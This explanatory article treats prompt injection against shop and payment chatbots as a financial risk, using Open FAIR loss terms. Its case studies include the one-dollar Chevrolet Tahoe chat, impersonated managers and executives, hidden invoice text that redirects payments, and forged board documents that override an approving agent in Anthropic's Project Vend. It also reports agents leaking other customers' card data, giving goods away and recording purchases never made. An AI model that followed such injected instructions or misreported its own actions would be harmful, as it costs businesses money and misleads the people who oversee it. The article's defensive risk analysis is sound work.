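# Prompt injection as a loss event: the risk in purchasing and payment chatbots

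## Prompt injection and what counts as a loss event

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend it to follow. A language model is an AI system that produces text, or requests to other software, from the text it receives. ChatGPT and the assistants on many shop websites run on language models. An injection usually ends in a silly or embarrassing reply if the chatbot can only talk, but it can cost money if the chatbot can grant a discount, choose a supplier or send a payment. Risk analysts use separate terms for an attack and a loss because several steps lie between the injected text and the lost money, and an attack can fail at any of them.

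### One stream of text

A shop gives its chatbot written instructions in advance to answer questions about the stock, be polite and offer no discount above ten per cent. When a customer types a message, the chatbot's software may fetch a page of the returns policy or a product description to help answer it. The software then joins the shop's instructions, the customer's message and any fetched page into one long text and passes that to the model. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), then the token after that, until the reply is complete.

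Most computer programs keep different kinds of input apart, but a language model reads everything as a single text, usually called its context. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, trace prompt injection to this arrangement, in which only textual separators divide inputs that deserve very different levels of trust.

Developers tag each part of a model's context as coming from the operator, the user or an outside source. They intend the model to prioritize operator instructions over user messages, and to treat outside material as information rather than instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested what the tags do inside a model. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained classifiers to identify a passage's tag from the model's internal activity alone. Because the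 passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. Yet on injected text, the same classifiers identified the role that the text imitated, so a web page that sounded like a user was classified as a user, whatever its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make a model leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

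This affects how reassuring it is when a model refuses an attack. If the model identified the text as outside material, rewording the attack makes no difference, but if the text only resembled attacks in the model's training, a new wording may get through. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on that resemblance.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the person talking to the chatbot types the injected text. The standard harmless example comes from September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Goodside asked the model to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and answer with a joke phrase, and the model followed it. Goodside then added a warning to the translation request that the text might contain tricks, but the model gave the joke phrase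 again.

Indirect injection hides instructions in material the chatbot reads, such as an invoice, an email or a web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter's own software passes the line to the model.

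A customer who injects text directly is usually working against the business that runs the chatbot. With indirect injection, the victim is often the person using the chatbot, who may never see the injected text. Some cases fall in between. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) describes a victim who unknowingly enters an attacker's instructions by copying a passage from the attacker's website and pasting it into a chatbot.

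Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* documents a private report of prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Ten days later, a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, coined the name. The software developer Simon Willison proposed the same name independently that September, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), and made it widely known. He later acknowledged that @himbodhisattva had used it first (Willison, 2025). Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect injection in February 2023.

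### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to send questions and commands to a database. A carelessly written website inserts a visitor's input directly into a prepared SQL command, such as one that finds the user with a given name. If the visitor enters SQL instead of a name, the database can treat it as part of the command. Willison gives the textbook example of a "username" that makes the database delete its whole table of users.

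Programmers have a dependable remedy, the parameterised query. The program first fixes the structure of the command, leaving a gap for the name, and then supplies the name. Because the structure is already fixed, the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a name, and a hostile entry matches no user. The remedy does not depend on recognising hostile input, so it also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

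Willison first hoped for something similar in language models, with instructions in one slot and data in another. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted the two separately and that injections in the data slot still worked. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that making the idea work was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, given how language models are now designed.

Parameterised queries rely on SQL's strict rules for telling a command from a value, which the database applies mechanically. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that ordinary language has no such rules, while developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. "Please use the new account number below" may be a fact about a supplier, a request to the reader or an attack, and the form of the sentence does not show which.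 Separate input fields for instructions and data do not help much if the model uses the contents of both together to predict the next token.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls labels and warnings useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary, and lists stronger forms of separation as a research direction. David C considers the SQL comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equally complete fix, which David C doubts will come. David C prefers another old idea from computer security, the "confused deputy", which is a program that an outsider can trick into using powers the outsider lacks. This is the better model for systems that handle money, because it directs attention to the program's powers.

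### When the model can make a payment

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as answer. The connection is simpler than it sounds. The model still only produces text, but some of that text takes the form of a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters. For a payment the parameters might be a recipient and an amount:

`pay(recipient = "Hartley Paper, account ending 4471", amount = 1840.00)`

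Ordinary software carries out the request. The result goes back into the model's context, and the model produces its next step. Wang and colleagues describe this as a loop, and on each pass the tools can bring in more text that the agent's operator did not write.

Suppose an office manager asks such an agent to pay the month's bills. The agent opens Hartley Paper's invoice, where an attacker has placed text directing payment to a different account. If the model follows it, the tool call has the same form as a legitimate one but a different account number. The payment software receives a recipient and an amount, with no record of which text in the context led to them, so it cannot tell whether the call reflects the manager's wishes or the attacker's. Injected text can also change the amount or prompt a payment the manager didn't request. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that retrieved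 text could control whether and how a model called other software.

Telling the agent to ignore everything in an invoice would not work, because the agent needs the account number and the sum from the invoice to pay it. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent, meaning that the user has authorised the agent to let what it reads determine what it does. They found that many defences and tests do not account for these tasks, and that some defences look effective only because they suppress the outside material that a real task would need. Payment work includes many context-dependent tasks. An attacker's text does not have to look like a command if it can pass for an ordinary detail of the bill.

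An agent's tools also determine how much damage an injection can do. David C judges that damage by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. An agent that can pay any sum to any account puts the whole balance at risk. Much less is at risk if the agent can pay only existing suppliers, up to $500 at a time, even if its model is just as easy to deceive.

### From attack to loss

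An analyst needs definitions to say how much less. The Open Group, a consortium that publishes technology standards, maintains a widely used set called Open FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk). It applies to any kind of risk, and the definitions in The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* fit payment agents easily.

| Term | Open FAIR definition | Example with a payment agent |
|---|---|---|
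| Threat event | A threat agent (here, an attacker) acts against an asset | An attacker submits an invoice with a hidden instruction to change the payee |
| Loss event | The action succeeds in breaching or impairing the asset | The agent pays the attacker |
| Susceptibility, also called vulnerability | The probability that a threat event becomes a loss event | The share of such invoices that end in a payment to the attacker |
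| Loss magnitude | The probable size of the economic loss from a loss event | The money not recovered, plus the cost of dealing with the incident |

In Open FAIR, "vulnerability" is a probability between 0 and 100%, but most security engineers use the word for a flaw in a piece of software. The 2025 edition of the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* uses "susceptibility" as its main term, which avoids the confusion.

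An attack that fails is only a threat event, even if the injection itself works. The model may follow the attacker's text and produce a fraudulent tool call, but an authorisation check (a fixed rule in ordinary software outside the model) can block the call before any money moves. Susceptibility to a payment loss is therefore the chance that the model produces the fraudulent call multiplied by the chance that the call then goes through. Researchers who test models in isolation measure only how often the model follows the injected instructions, so their figures can be far higher than the susceptibility of a well-guarded payment system.

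Whether a prompt injection counts as a loss event depends largely on which asset the analyst is considering. An attacker who makes a chatbot produce nonsense causes no loss event if the asset is the company's bank account, but might cause one if the asset is the chatbot itself, as a working part of the business, and the nonsense reduces its value or creates a liability. The car dealer's chatbot that agreed in 2023 to sell a car for one dollar is a borderline case, because nothing was lost on the sale.

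Susceptibility is also specific to the kind of attack. The Open Group compares it to the strength of a rope, which can hold a hanging weight well and still burn easily. Its *Risk Analysis (O-RA) Standard* therefore advises separate analyses where attackers use different routes or attack at very different rates. A shop whose chatbot talks to the public and also reads supplier emails has at least two susceptibilities to estimate.

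The calculation itself is short. Agee, in *FAIR Terminology 101*, gives the first step:

**loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility**

Both frequencies refer to the same period, normally a year. Multiplying by the average size of a loss then gives the average loss for that period:

**expected loss = loss event frequency × average loss magnitude**

In an invented example, 500 attempts a year at a susceptibility of 0.4% produce two loss events, and at an average of $3,000 each the expected loss is $6,000 a year. The second formula assumes that the size of a loss does not depend on the number of losses, which fits the standard's assumption that its factors are independent. A single attacker who finds a working method and repeats it across hundreds of invoices would make that assumption much less realistic.

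An average annual loss also doesn't show how large a single loss could be. Twenty losses of $300 every year and one loss of $120,000 every twenty years both average $6,000 a year, but a small firm might absorb the small losses and not survive the large one. The Open Group notes that most losses from information systems are small, with a remote chance of a very large one. Its analysts therefore simulate thousands of possible years and look at the whole spread of results, using the average as one of several summaries.

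Loss magnitude covers more than the stolen sum. The standard lists six forms of loss: lost productivity, the cost of responding, the cost of replacing what was lost (including covering losses from fraud), fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damage to reputation. A company that recovers every dollar of a diverted payment may still have paid staff and lawyers to get it back. Under the standard, an undetected event remains a threat event and becomes a loss event on discovery. This is slightly strange for a diverted payment, since the money has already gone, but it is a fair reminder that incident counts can include only events somebody has noticed.

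All of these amounts depend on whose loss the analyst is measuring. Open FAIR measures loss from the viewpoint of the primary stakeholder, its term for the party that bears the economic loss. Suppose an agent sends $10,000 of its company's money to a fraudster and the company's bank refunds it. The company would count a few days of staff time as its loss, while the bank would count the $10,000 and the cost of handling the claim. Other people's losses count only when they lead to a cost for the primary stakeholder. The Open Group gives the example of a payment processor that suffers a breach. The processor's recovery costs count immediately, but the fraud that consumers suffer afterwards counts only to the extent that they demand relief and the processor has to pay for credit monitoring or defend a lawsuit.

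## The Chevrolet dealership chatbot and the one-dollar car

Chevrolet of Watsonville is a car dealership about an hour south of San Jose, California. In December 2023 its website had a ChatGPT-based sales chatbot from Fullpath, which sells marketing software to car dealers. Within a few days, visitors got the chatbot to write computer code, recommend a Tesla and agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar, though no such sale took place.

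### The conversations

On Saturday 16 December, Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the dealership's site when he noticed that the chat window advertised ChatGPT. He told Business Insider (*A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site*, 2023) that he wanted to see how general the chatbot was, so he asked the least relevant question he could think of. According to VentureBeat, he asked for a Python program to solve the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and the chatbot wrote one. White posted screenshots on Mastodon, and hours later somebody copied them to X, where they went viral. The Deep Dive's *A Car Dealership in California Is Using ChatGPT for Customer Support* describes a post on Threads that recommended the chatbot as a way to get ChatGPT's paid version without the $20 monthly fee.

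White did not need a trick to get the chatbot to write code. ChatGPT could already do that, and whatever instructions the chatbot had did not prevent it. His request is direct injection only in a loose sense, since he asked for something the dealership hadn't intended but did not try to override any instructions. The Tesla recommendation was even more innocent, because a user asked for an American-made luxury sedan with fast charging and self-driving features and the chatbot gave a reasonable answer.

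Colin Fraser, a data scientist, tried to override the chatbot by posing as a manager at the dealership. DailyAI's *Chevy dealer’s chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* (2023) reports that he gave it permission to negotiate and told it to close the sale. He then wrote as the customer and offered $17,000 for a 2020 Chevrolet Trax with a list price of $18,633. The chatbot asked the "manager" whether it could accept. Fraser, playing both parts, got the car for $17,300. The Decoder's *People buy brand-new Chevrolets for $1 from a ChatGPT chatbot* lists the extras, including a test drive with a restaurant visit, a car cover with his initials and a weekend at a luxury resort.

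The chatbot could not check who was typing. The messages Fraser wrote as the manager went into the same context as the dealership's real instructions and sounded like a manager's. Ye and colleagues found that this kind of imitation can mislead a model about where text comes from. Asking a manager before accepting a low offer is normally a sensible safeguard, but it was useless here because the question and the answer both went through the chat window, so the customer could approve his own discount.

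Chris Bakke, a technology executive, needed only two messages to get the dealership's chatbot to agree to a one-dollar sale, according to GM Authority's *GM Dealer Chat Bot Agrees To Sell 2024 Chevy Tahoe For $1* (2023). The first told the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to end every reply with a line declaring the offer legally binding. The chatbot accepted these instructions. Bakke then asked for a 2024 Tahoe and said his maximum budget was one dollar. The chatbot agreed and added the closing line.

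The first message had settled the answer before Bakke mentioned a car. The declaration of legal force was his own wording coming back to him, so it is no evidence that the chatbot had weighed the price or had any authority to sell. (Whether such a promise could bind the seller anyway is a separate, legal question.)

The dealership then added a restriction, but another user soon got round it. The user told the chatbot to give Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, anything he wanted for free, then labelled the next message as coming from Altman. The chatbot offered him whatever he liked. The restriction may have dealt with the earlier wording, but the chatbot still accepted any identity a visitor typed.

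### What the Tahoe was worth

Press reports put the price of the Tahoe anywhere from about $53,000 to $81,000, mostly because Bakke didn't name a version. Edmunds lists the 2024 model at $58,195 for the basic LS and $78,895 for the High Country, the most expensive version. Both prices include a destination fee, which Autotrader gives as $1,995. Cars.com's *2024 Chevrolet Tahoe LS specs & colors* lists them without the fee at $56,200 and $76,900.

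VentureBeat used the lowest price with the fee. Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot into ‘selling’ him a Chevy* gives "over $76,000" for a fully loaded car, which matches the High Country without the fee. One headline in the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet Dealer Chatbot Agrees to Sell Tahoe for $1* gives $81,000, which fits a High Country with four-wheel drive and the fee. WardsAuto gives a base price of $53,659, which fits none of these.

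The best single figure is $58,195, since Bakke asked for no extras. That is the customer's price, and the dealership's own cost is lower. Edmunds puts the invoice price of the basic model at $55,160.

### How the companies responded

Fullpath found out on Sunday, when an automatic alert flagged unusual traffic on a client's website and an employee came across one of the posts. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, and his team quickly shut down the chatbot on the Watsonville site. The company also released an update to identify and ban such users. Other dealers had similar trouble, and VentureBeat reported that the affected dealerships were starting to disable their chatbots.

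Reporters who tried the trick elsewhere had mixed results. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1* (2023) reports that, about a day after the first posts, Fullpath chatbots at other dealers refused every question unrelated to cars. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes another failed attempt. Gizmodo's *I’d Buy That for a Dollar* reports more success at a Massachusetts dealership, whose chatbot discussed Harry Potter and wrote a poem about Chevrolet before the service blocked the reporter.

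The dealership honoured none of the offers and said little about the incident. A salesperson told Business Insider that staff knew of strange activity on the website and that the marketing team was in meetings all Monday. General Motors, which makes Chevrolets, issued a statement about the "incredible opportunities" of AI and the importance of having people check what it produces. It also told GM Authority that dealers choose such third-party tools themselves. According to Upworthy, the live chat later returned to the Watsonville site, apparently without permission to negotiate.

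### A curiosity or a loss event?

There are good reasons to treat the incident as a curiosity. No car was sold, and Horwitz said that the chatbot never disclosed confidential dealership data. Every chat carried a disclaimer telling customers to verify information with the dealership. Most attempts failed, and a Business Insider reporter who saw some of the logs confirmed that the chatbot often refused silly requests. The visitors also seem to have been more interested in taking screenshots than in buying a car.

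Fullpath's figures need some care, though. Fullpath says in The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot* that there were more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chatbot and that it "thwarted every attempt". Horwitz (2023), in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, counts hundreds of attempted hacks, all of which failed, and 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things, of which 99% failed. Horwitz puts the one-dollar car in the second group. The two accounts are compatible only if the first uses "hack" in a narrow sense, such as getting at the dealership's data.

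A 99% failure rate over 3,000 attempts means that about 30 succeeded. That would be a poor result for a chatbot that could give away cars, though it is respectable for one that can only embarrass its owner. The attempts were of many kinds, so the 1% success rate does not measure susceptibility to price manipulation.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. Horwitz told Business Insider that people "were at it for hours". If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a person who learns from each refusal might do better. Horwitz is probably right that ordinary shoppers don't behave like this, but more people would attack a chatbot that could really sell them a car for a dollar.

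Whether the Watsonville case was a loss event depends on the loss scenario, which The Open Group defines as the story of a loss in one sentence, told from the primary stakeholder's viewpoint. If the scenario is "a visitor talks the chatbot into a sale and the dealership loses a Tahoe", Bakke's conversation was only a threat event, because the dealership never lost a Tahoe. But the case was a loss event, though a small one, if the scenario is "visitors misuse the sales chatbot and the dealership loses the use of it for a time". Fullpath chose to switch the chatbot off, and it would otherwise have gone on answering ordinary customers, but a business that has to switch off a tool to stop its misuse has still lost the tool for as long as it stays off.

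Fullpath's *AI Chat Impact Report* (2026) credits the company's chat product with 16,115 leads, or potential customers whom sales staff can follow up, in March 2026. Horwitz estimated in 2023 that several hundred dealers used the chatbots, which would work out to a few dozen leads per dealer each month. At that rate, the Watsonville dealership might have lost a handful of leads in a few days offline, and some of those customers would have telephoned instead. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the product and its client list have changed since 2023.

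Fullpath's staff did much of the work of responding: they had to shut down the chatbot, go through the logs, write an update and answer reporters. The company also tried to profit from the attention by offering a free 30-day trial "in honor of the viral traffic". An Open FAIR analysis leaves out gains, so any new business from the trial would not reduce the loss.

### Adding one permission at a time

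Staff at the Watsonville dealership decided whether to keep a promise its chatbot made. Such a promise costs money only if the business honours it or a court enforces it. OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026) describes a dealership that did honour one. Its chatbot offered a customer an inflated price for his car by mistake, not because of prompt injection. The dealership withdrew the offer but reinstated it after media attention.

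Suppose the Watsonville dealership connects its chatbot to other software, one tool at a time and without authorisation checks, and Bakke sends the same two messages.

**Issuing a coupon.** The model produces a tool call for a discount of $58,194, and the software issues a code. The dealership has not lost any money yet, because a salesperson has to accept the code and would almost certainly question it. Bakke would have stronger grounds for complaint, since the discount exists in the dealership's own records. The risk is greater for an online shop whose checkout redeems codes automatically, especially if the codes are reusable and somebody posts one on X.

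Software that can reserve stock could take a particular Tahoe off sale. This can cost the dealership money even if nobody there would take the price seriously, because other customers cannot buy the car until somebody cancels the reservation. The most the dealership could lose per car is the profit on a missed sale. For the basic model, the gap between list and invoice price is about $3,000. Thirty successful conversations could take 30 cars off sale over a weekend.

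**Taking payment.** The software charges Bakke's card one dollar and marks the order as paid. The dealership still has the car, so if it can lawfully cancel the order, it can refund the dollar and lose little more than staff time. However, the next employee or program to handle the order may receive only a paid invoice, with no record of the conversation that produced the price.

**Releasing the goods.** If the software releases any car whose order is marked as paid, the Tahoe leaves the lot, and the dealership incurs the loss at this step. It would have received one dollar, and replacing a basic model at invoice price would cost $55,160 unless it could find Bakke and recover the vehicle.

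The release tool would be fairly safe if the price came from the dealership's own price list. A loss occurs only if the conversation can set the price and nobody checks it before the car goes. Staff normally have several chances to check when selling a car, because someone has to prepare the paperwork and hand over the keys. A shop that sells gift cards or downloads may deliver them within seconds of payment, which leaves staff almost no time to check the price.

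Some dealers already use AI agents for parts of a sale. Ekho, which sells software to dealers, has an AI sales agent that can take a buyer into an online checkout during the conversation but cannot sign or pay for the buyer. Fullpath now offers agents that book appointments and pass leads to staff. CDG News (2026) reported that an AI agent at a Subaru dealership in Salt Lake City had closed a deal with a buyer's AI agent. Chris Hudson, the dealership's general manager, believes it was the first such sale and said that a person may step in afterwards for matters such as finance.

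With permissions like these, Fraser's bargain might be harder to stop than Bakke's. Almost any minimum price would block a one-dollar Tahoe. Fraser's discount on the Trax was $1,333, or about 7%, which would pass a rule allowing discounts of up to 10%. The resort weekend would not show up in the price of the car.

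## Sales chatbots: discounts, refunds and promises that may bind

The Watsonville dealership kept its Tahoe because its chatbot could not release a car and nobody tried to enforce the promise in court. A seller can lose money on a chatbot's concession if other software carries it out or if it is legally binding. A customer who has only a promise must persuade the seller or sue, but once the seller's software has sent the goods, the seller has to pursue the customer for the loss.

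### A discount code that failed at the checkout

In February 2026 the owner of a small British online shop asked for legal advice on Reddit about a customer who had got an 80% discount from the shop's chatbot. The owner's post is the only first-hand account. dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant* reports that the chatbot answered questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. and could record orders and contact details. According to the owner, it had worked well for more than six months. Then a customer spent an hour with it, got it to demonstrate its skill with percentages, moved on to discounts on a theoretical order and pretended to be impressed. The chatbot produced a coupon code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%.

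The chatbot had made up the code, and the checkout rejected it. As Hinojosa recounts in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, the customer then paid a deposit on an order reportedly worth more than £8,000 and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order, the customer threatened to sue, and the owner refunded the deposit.

If £8,000 was the price before the discount, honouring the code would have cost the shop £6,400. The checkout worked as an authorisation check, because it did not recognise the code and the chatbot could not make it valid. In the comment, the customer asked staff to bypass that check by applying the discount by hand, and a hurried employee might have done so.

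### An agent that could edit prices

The outcome is different if the chatbot's tools can change the seller's records. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test of such a chatbot by Tenable, a security company. Its researchers used Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for making agents without writing code, to build a travel-booking agent that could create, look up and update reservations. They also gave the agent instructions restricting its behavior.

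The agent's builders intended its update tool for changes such as new travel dates or an extra guest, but the tool could write to every field in the reservation, including the price. With a short injected request, they got the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

The lookup tool had a similar weakness. The researchers had chosen one that returned a single reservation at a time, so that customers would see only their own. When they asked about several reservation numbers at once, the agent called the tool repeatedly and returned other customers' card details. A limit on each tool call does not limit the total across calls, so a $500 cap on each refund does not cap total refunds.

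The test used fictitious customers and card numbers, and no one took a free trip. Tenable built the weak agent and sells a product for securing such agents, so the test can't indicate how many real companies leave the price editable. It does show why written instructions are a poor substitute for permissions. Tenable recommends restricting an agent to the fields it needs, even if that means splitting up the data.

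### Project Vend

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run a longer test with real goods. *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems for safety, supplied the stock and the labour. The agent, called Claudius, decided what to sell, set prices on the self-checkout and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service.

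Anthropic's staff talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, which many other customers then used to lower their own quoted prices. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the 25% staff discount, since 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days.

Manipulation explains only part of the shop's losses. The steepest drop in its value came from buying many metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. A request for a discount is also not always a prompt injection, because customers may haggle and a shopkeeper is supposed to respond to them. A discount costs the shop the same amount whether the customer tricks the model or just asks nicely, so a seller has good reason to limit discounts even if it expects no attacks.

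Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company used newer models and let Claudius see what it had paid for each item. The company also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which give up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount gives up only part. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many.

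The second agent, Cash, was a limited check on Claudius because it ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic had more success with procedures, such as making Claudius research costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. The staff had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, so better defences do not fully explain the improvement.

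Anthropic then let *The Wall Street Journal* try the system in its newsroom. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* that Claudius started with $1,000 and at first needed human approval for its orders, but could later spend up to $80 an order on its own. It refused outlandish requests until the newspaper opened the Slack channel to about 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, took 140 messages to persuade it to make everything free for two hours as an economic experiment. Another convinced it that charging for goods broke company policy, and prices fell to zero again.

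Cash stopped the giveaway. Long responded with forged documents showing that the board had suspended Cash's powers, and after some resistance Cash gave way. Claudius also ordered wine, a live fish and a PlayStation 5. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, and Wilkins does not explain how that order went through. After three weeks the shop was about $1,000 in debt. If that means $1,000 below zero, its total loss was about $2,000.

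The forgery worked for much the same reason as Fraser's impersonation of a manager at Watsonville. If the checkout software had blocked the sale of any item below cost, the board's supposed decision would have made no difference.

Newer agents may be harder to fool. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 *Fortune* journalists tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent assigned to buy supplies for a conference. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper and refused to buy firearms and marijuana. However, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs discussed the letter's rejection as a refusal to supply illegal goods, and models are extensively trained not to supply those. An agent that rejects a forged request for contraband might still accept a forged approval for a discount. Vendo also lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had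 not made, so a seller could not safely rely on the agent's records to spot fraud.

### What makes a promise binding

If a chatbot promises a concession but no tool carries it out, the customer needs a legal claim to enforce it. Helms, Krieser and Wolf (2024) explain the US law in *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?* Courts in England and Ontario start from similar principles, but their rules differ in detail.

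A contract needs an offer and an acceptance. A person makes an offer by showing willingness to make a bargain in a way that lets the other person reasonably believe that saying yes will conclude it. The terms must be definite enough to enforce, and each side must give or promise something in exchange. Courts don't usually ask whether the exchange was fair, so the low price alone would not stop a one-dollar sale from being a contract.

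It is harder to say whether a chatbot's words count as the seller's. In law, an agent is a person who acts on another's behalf, and a chatbot cannot be one because it is not a legal person. But a seller can make contracts through a chatbot, as it can through a vending machine. Helms and colleagues borrow an illustration from a standard restatement of US agency law, in which a man trains his dog to fetch beer from a shop that bills him later. When the dog starts going on its own, the man has to pay for that beer too, because the shopkeeper could not have known that he had not sent the dog.

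The shopkeeper's position resembles that of an employer under the doctrine of apparent authority. An employee has actual authority to do what the employer has permitted, and apparent authority to do what a customer could reasonably think the employer had permitted, judging by the employer's own conduct. A shop that invites customers to "agree a price with our assistant" gives its chatbot far more apparent authority than one that offers help with tracking a parcel. The chatbot's own claims about its powers, such as the closing line in Bakke's chat, don't add to that authority.

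A customer also cannot take advantage of an offer that is obviously a mistake or a joke. Helms and colleagues cite *Leonard v. Pepsico*, a 1999 case in which a customer tried and failed to claim a Harrier fighter jet that a television advertisement seemed to offer through a soft-drink loyalty scheme. A customer's claim to a chatbot's price weakens as that price gets further from anything the seller could plausibly want.

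### A plausible mistake at BMW Toronto

In 2026, BMW Toronto's chatbot made a much more believable buy-back offer by mistake, without any attack. Zack Giacomelli, facing a large repair bill, asked the dealership whether it would buy back his 2021 BMW X3. The chatbot, texting as "Quinn from BMW Toronto", offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he owed on his car loan. Giacomelli asked for slightly more; The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* gives his figure as C$28,000, while Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* gives C$28,500. Quinn replied that this sounded reasonable, said the team would consider it and proposed that he come in at 3:30 that day to "lock in" the deal.

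A salesperson then called to say that Quinn was a chatbot, that the offer was not valid, and that the dealership would pay about C$20,000. Scott Shadbolt, the dealership's sales manager, later told CBC News that an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the loan balance as the dealership's offer. He said the chatbot was only supposed to pass on offers from staff.

Giacomelli had a respectable case on authority and mistake. The dealership had Quinn discuss the sale without telling him it was a chatbot, and a price that would pay off the seller's loan is not absurd. Offer and acceptance are harder to show, because a counteroffer normally ends the original offer and Quinn had not clearly accepted the new figure. A lawyer consulted by CBC thought the appointment still made it reasonable to believe there was an agreement (Edelstein, 2026, *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra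 for Used X3*). Even if a court agreed, it would have had to decide the price, since the last figure discussed was the counteroffer.

Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000* reports that the dealership reinstated the C$27,162.79 offer after CBC called, and Giacomelli accepted it at once. No court had to decide the matter, and publicity had as much effect as a judgment might have had, but sooner. By its valuation, the dealership overpaid by about C$7,163, though the actual loss would depend on what it could sell the car for. Only staff now present buy-back offers to its customers.

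### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A customer can also win without proving a contract. The usual example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a Canadian tribunal in February 2024, which also involved a chatbot error rather than an attack. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after their grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that they could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page explaining that the airline did not give the reduction retroactively, but Moffatt did not open it. Air Canada refused the refund.

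British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears claims of up to C$5,000, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, this required that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement. It also required that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that the correct information was on its website and that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member who decided the case, named as Christopher Rivers in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), called the liability argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for all of it, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He also accepted that Moffatt would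 not have taken a last-minute flight at full fare. Air Canada had to pay the fare difference of C$650.88, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Helms and colleagues write that the tribunal "enforced the chatbot's promise", which describes the result but not the legal basis, which was misrepresentation. A successful contract claim aims to give the customer what the seller promised, whereas damages for misrepresentation compensate the customer for relying on a false statement. The two amounts happened to be the same in this case, but they would be very different if a chatbot told a customer that a $58,195 car cost one dollar and the customer spent nothing as a result.

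The ruling is also a limited guide to later cases. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) points out that the airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The airline might have tried to show that it had tested the system carefully and that the wrong answer was not negligent. It also does not seem to have relied on a disclaimer. Sookman adds that the chatbot reportedly did not use AI, which would make the case an application of older law on ordinary programs. In one such case in 1972, a US appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

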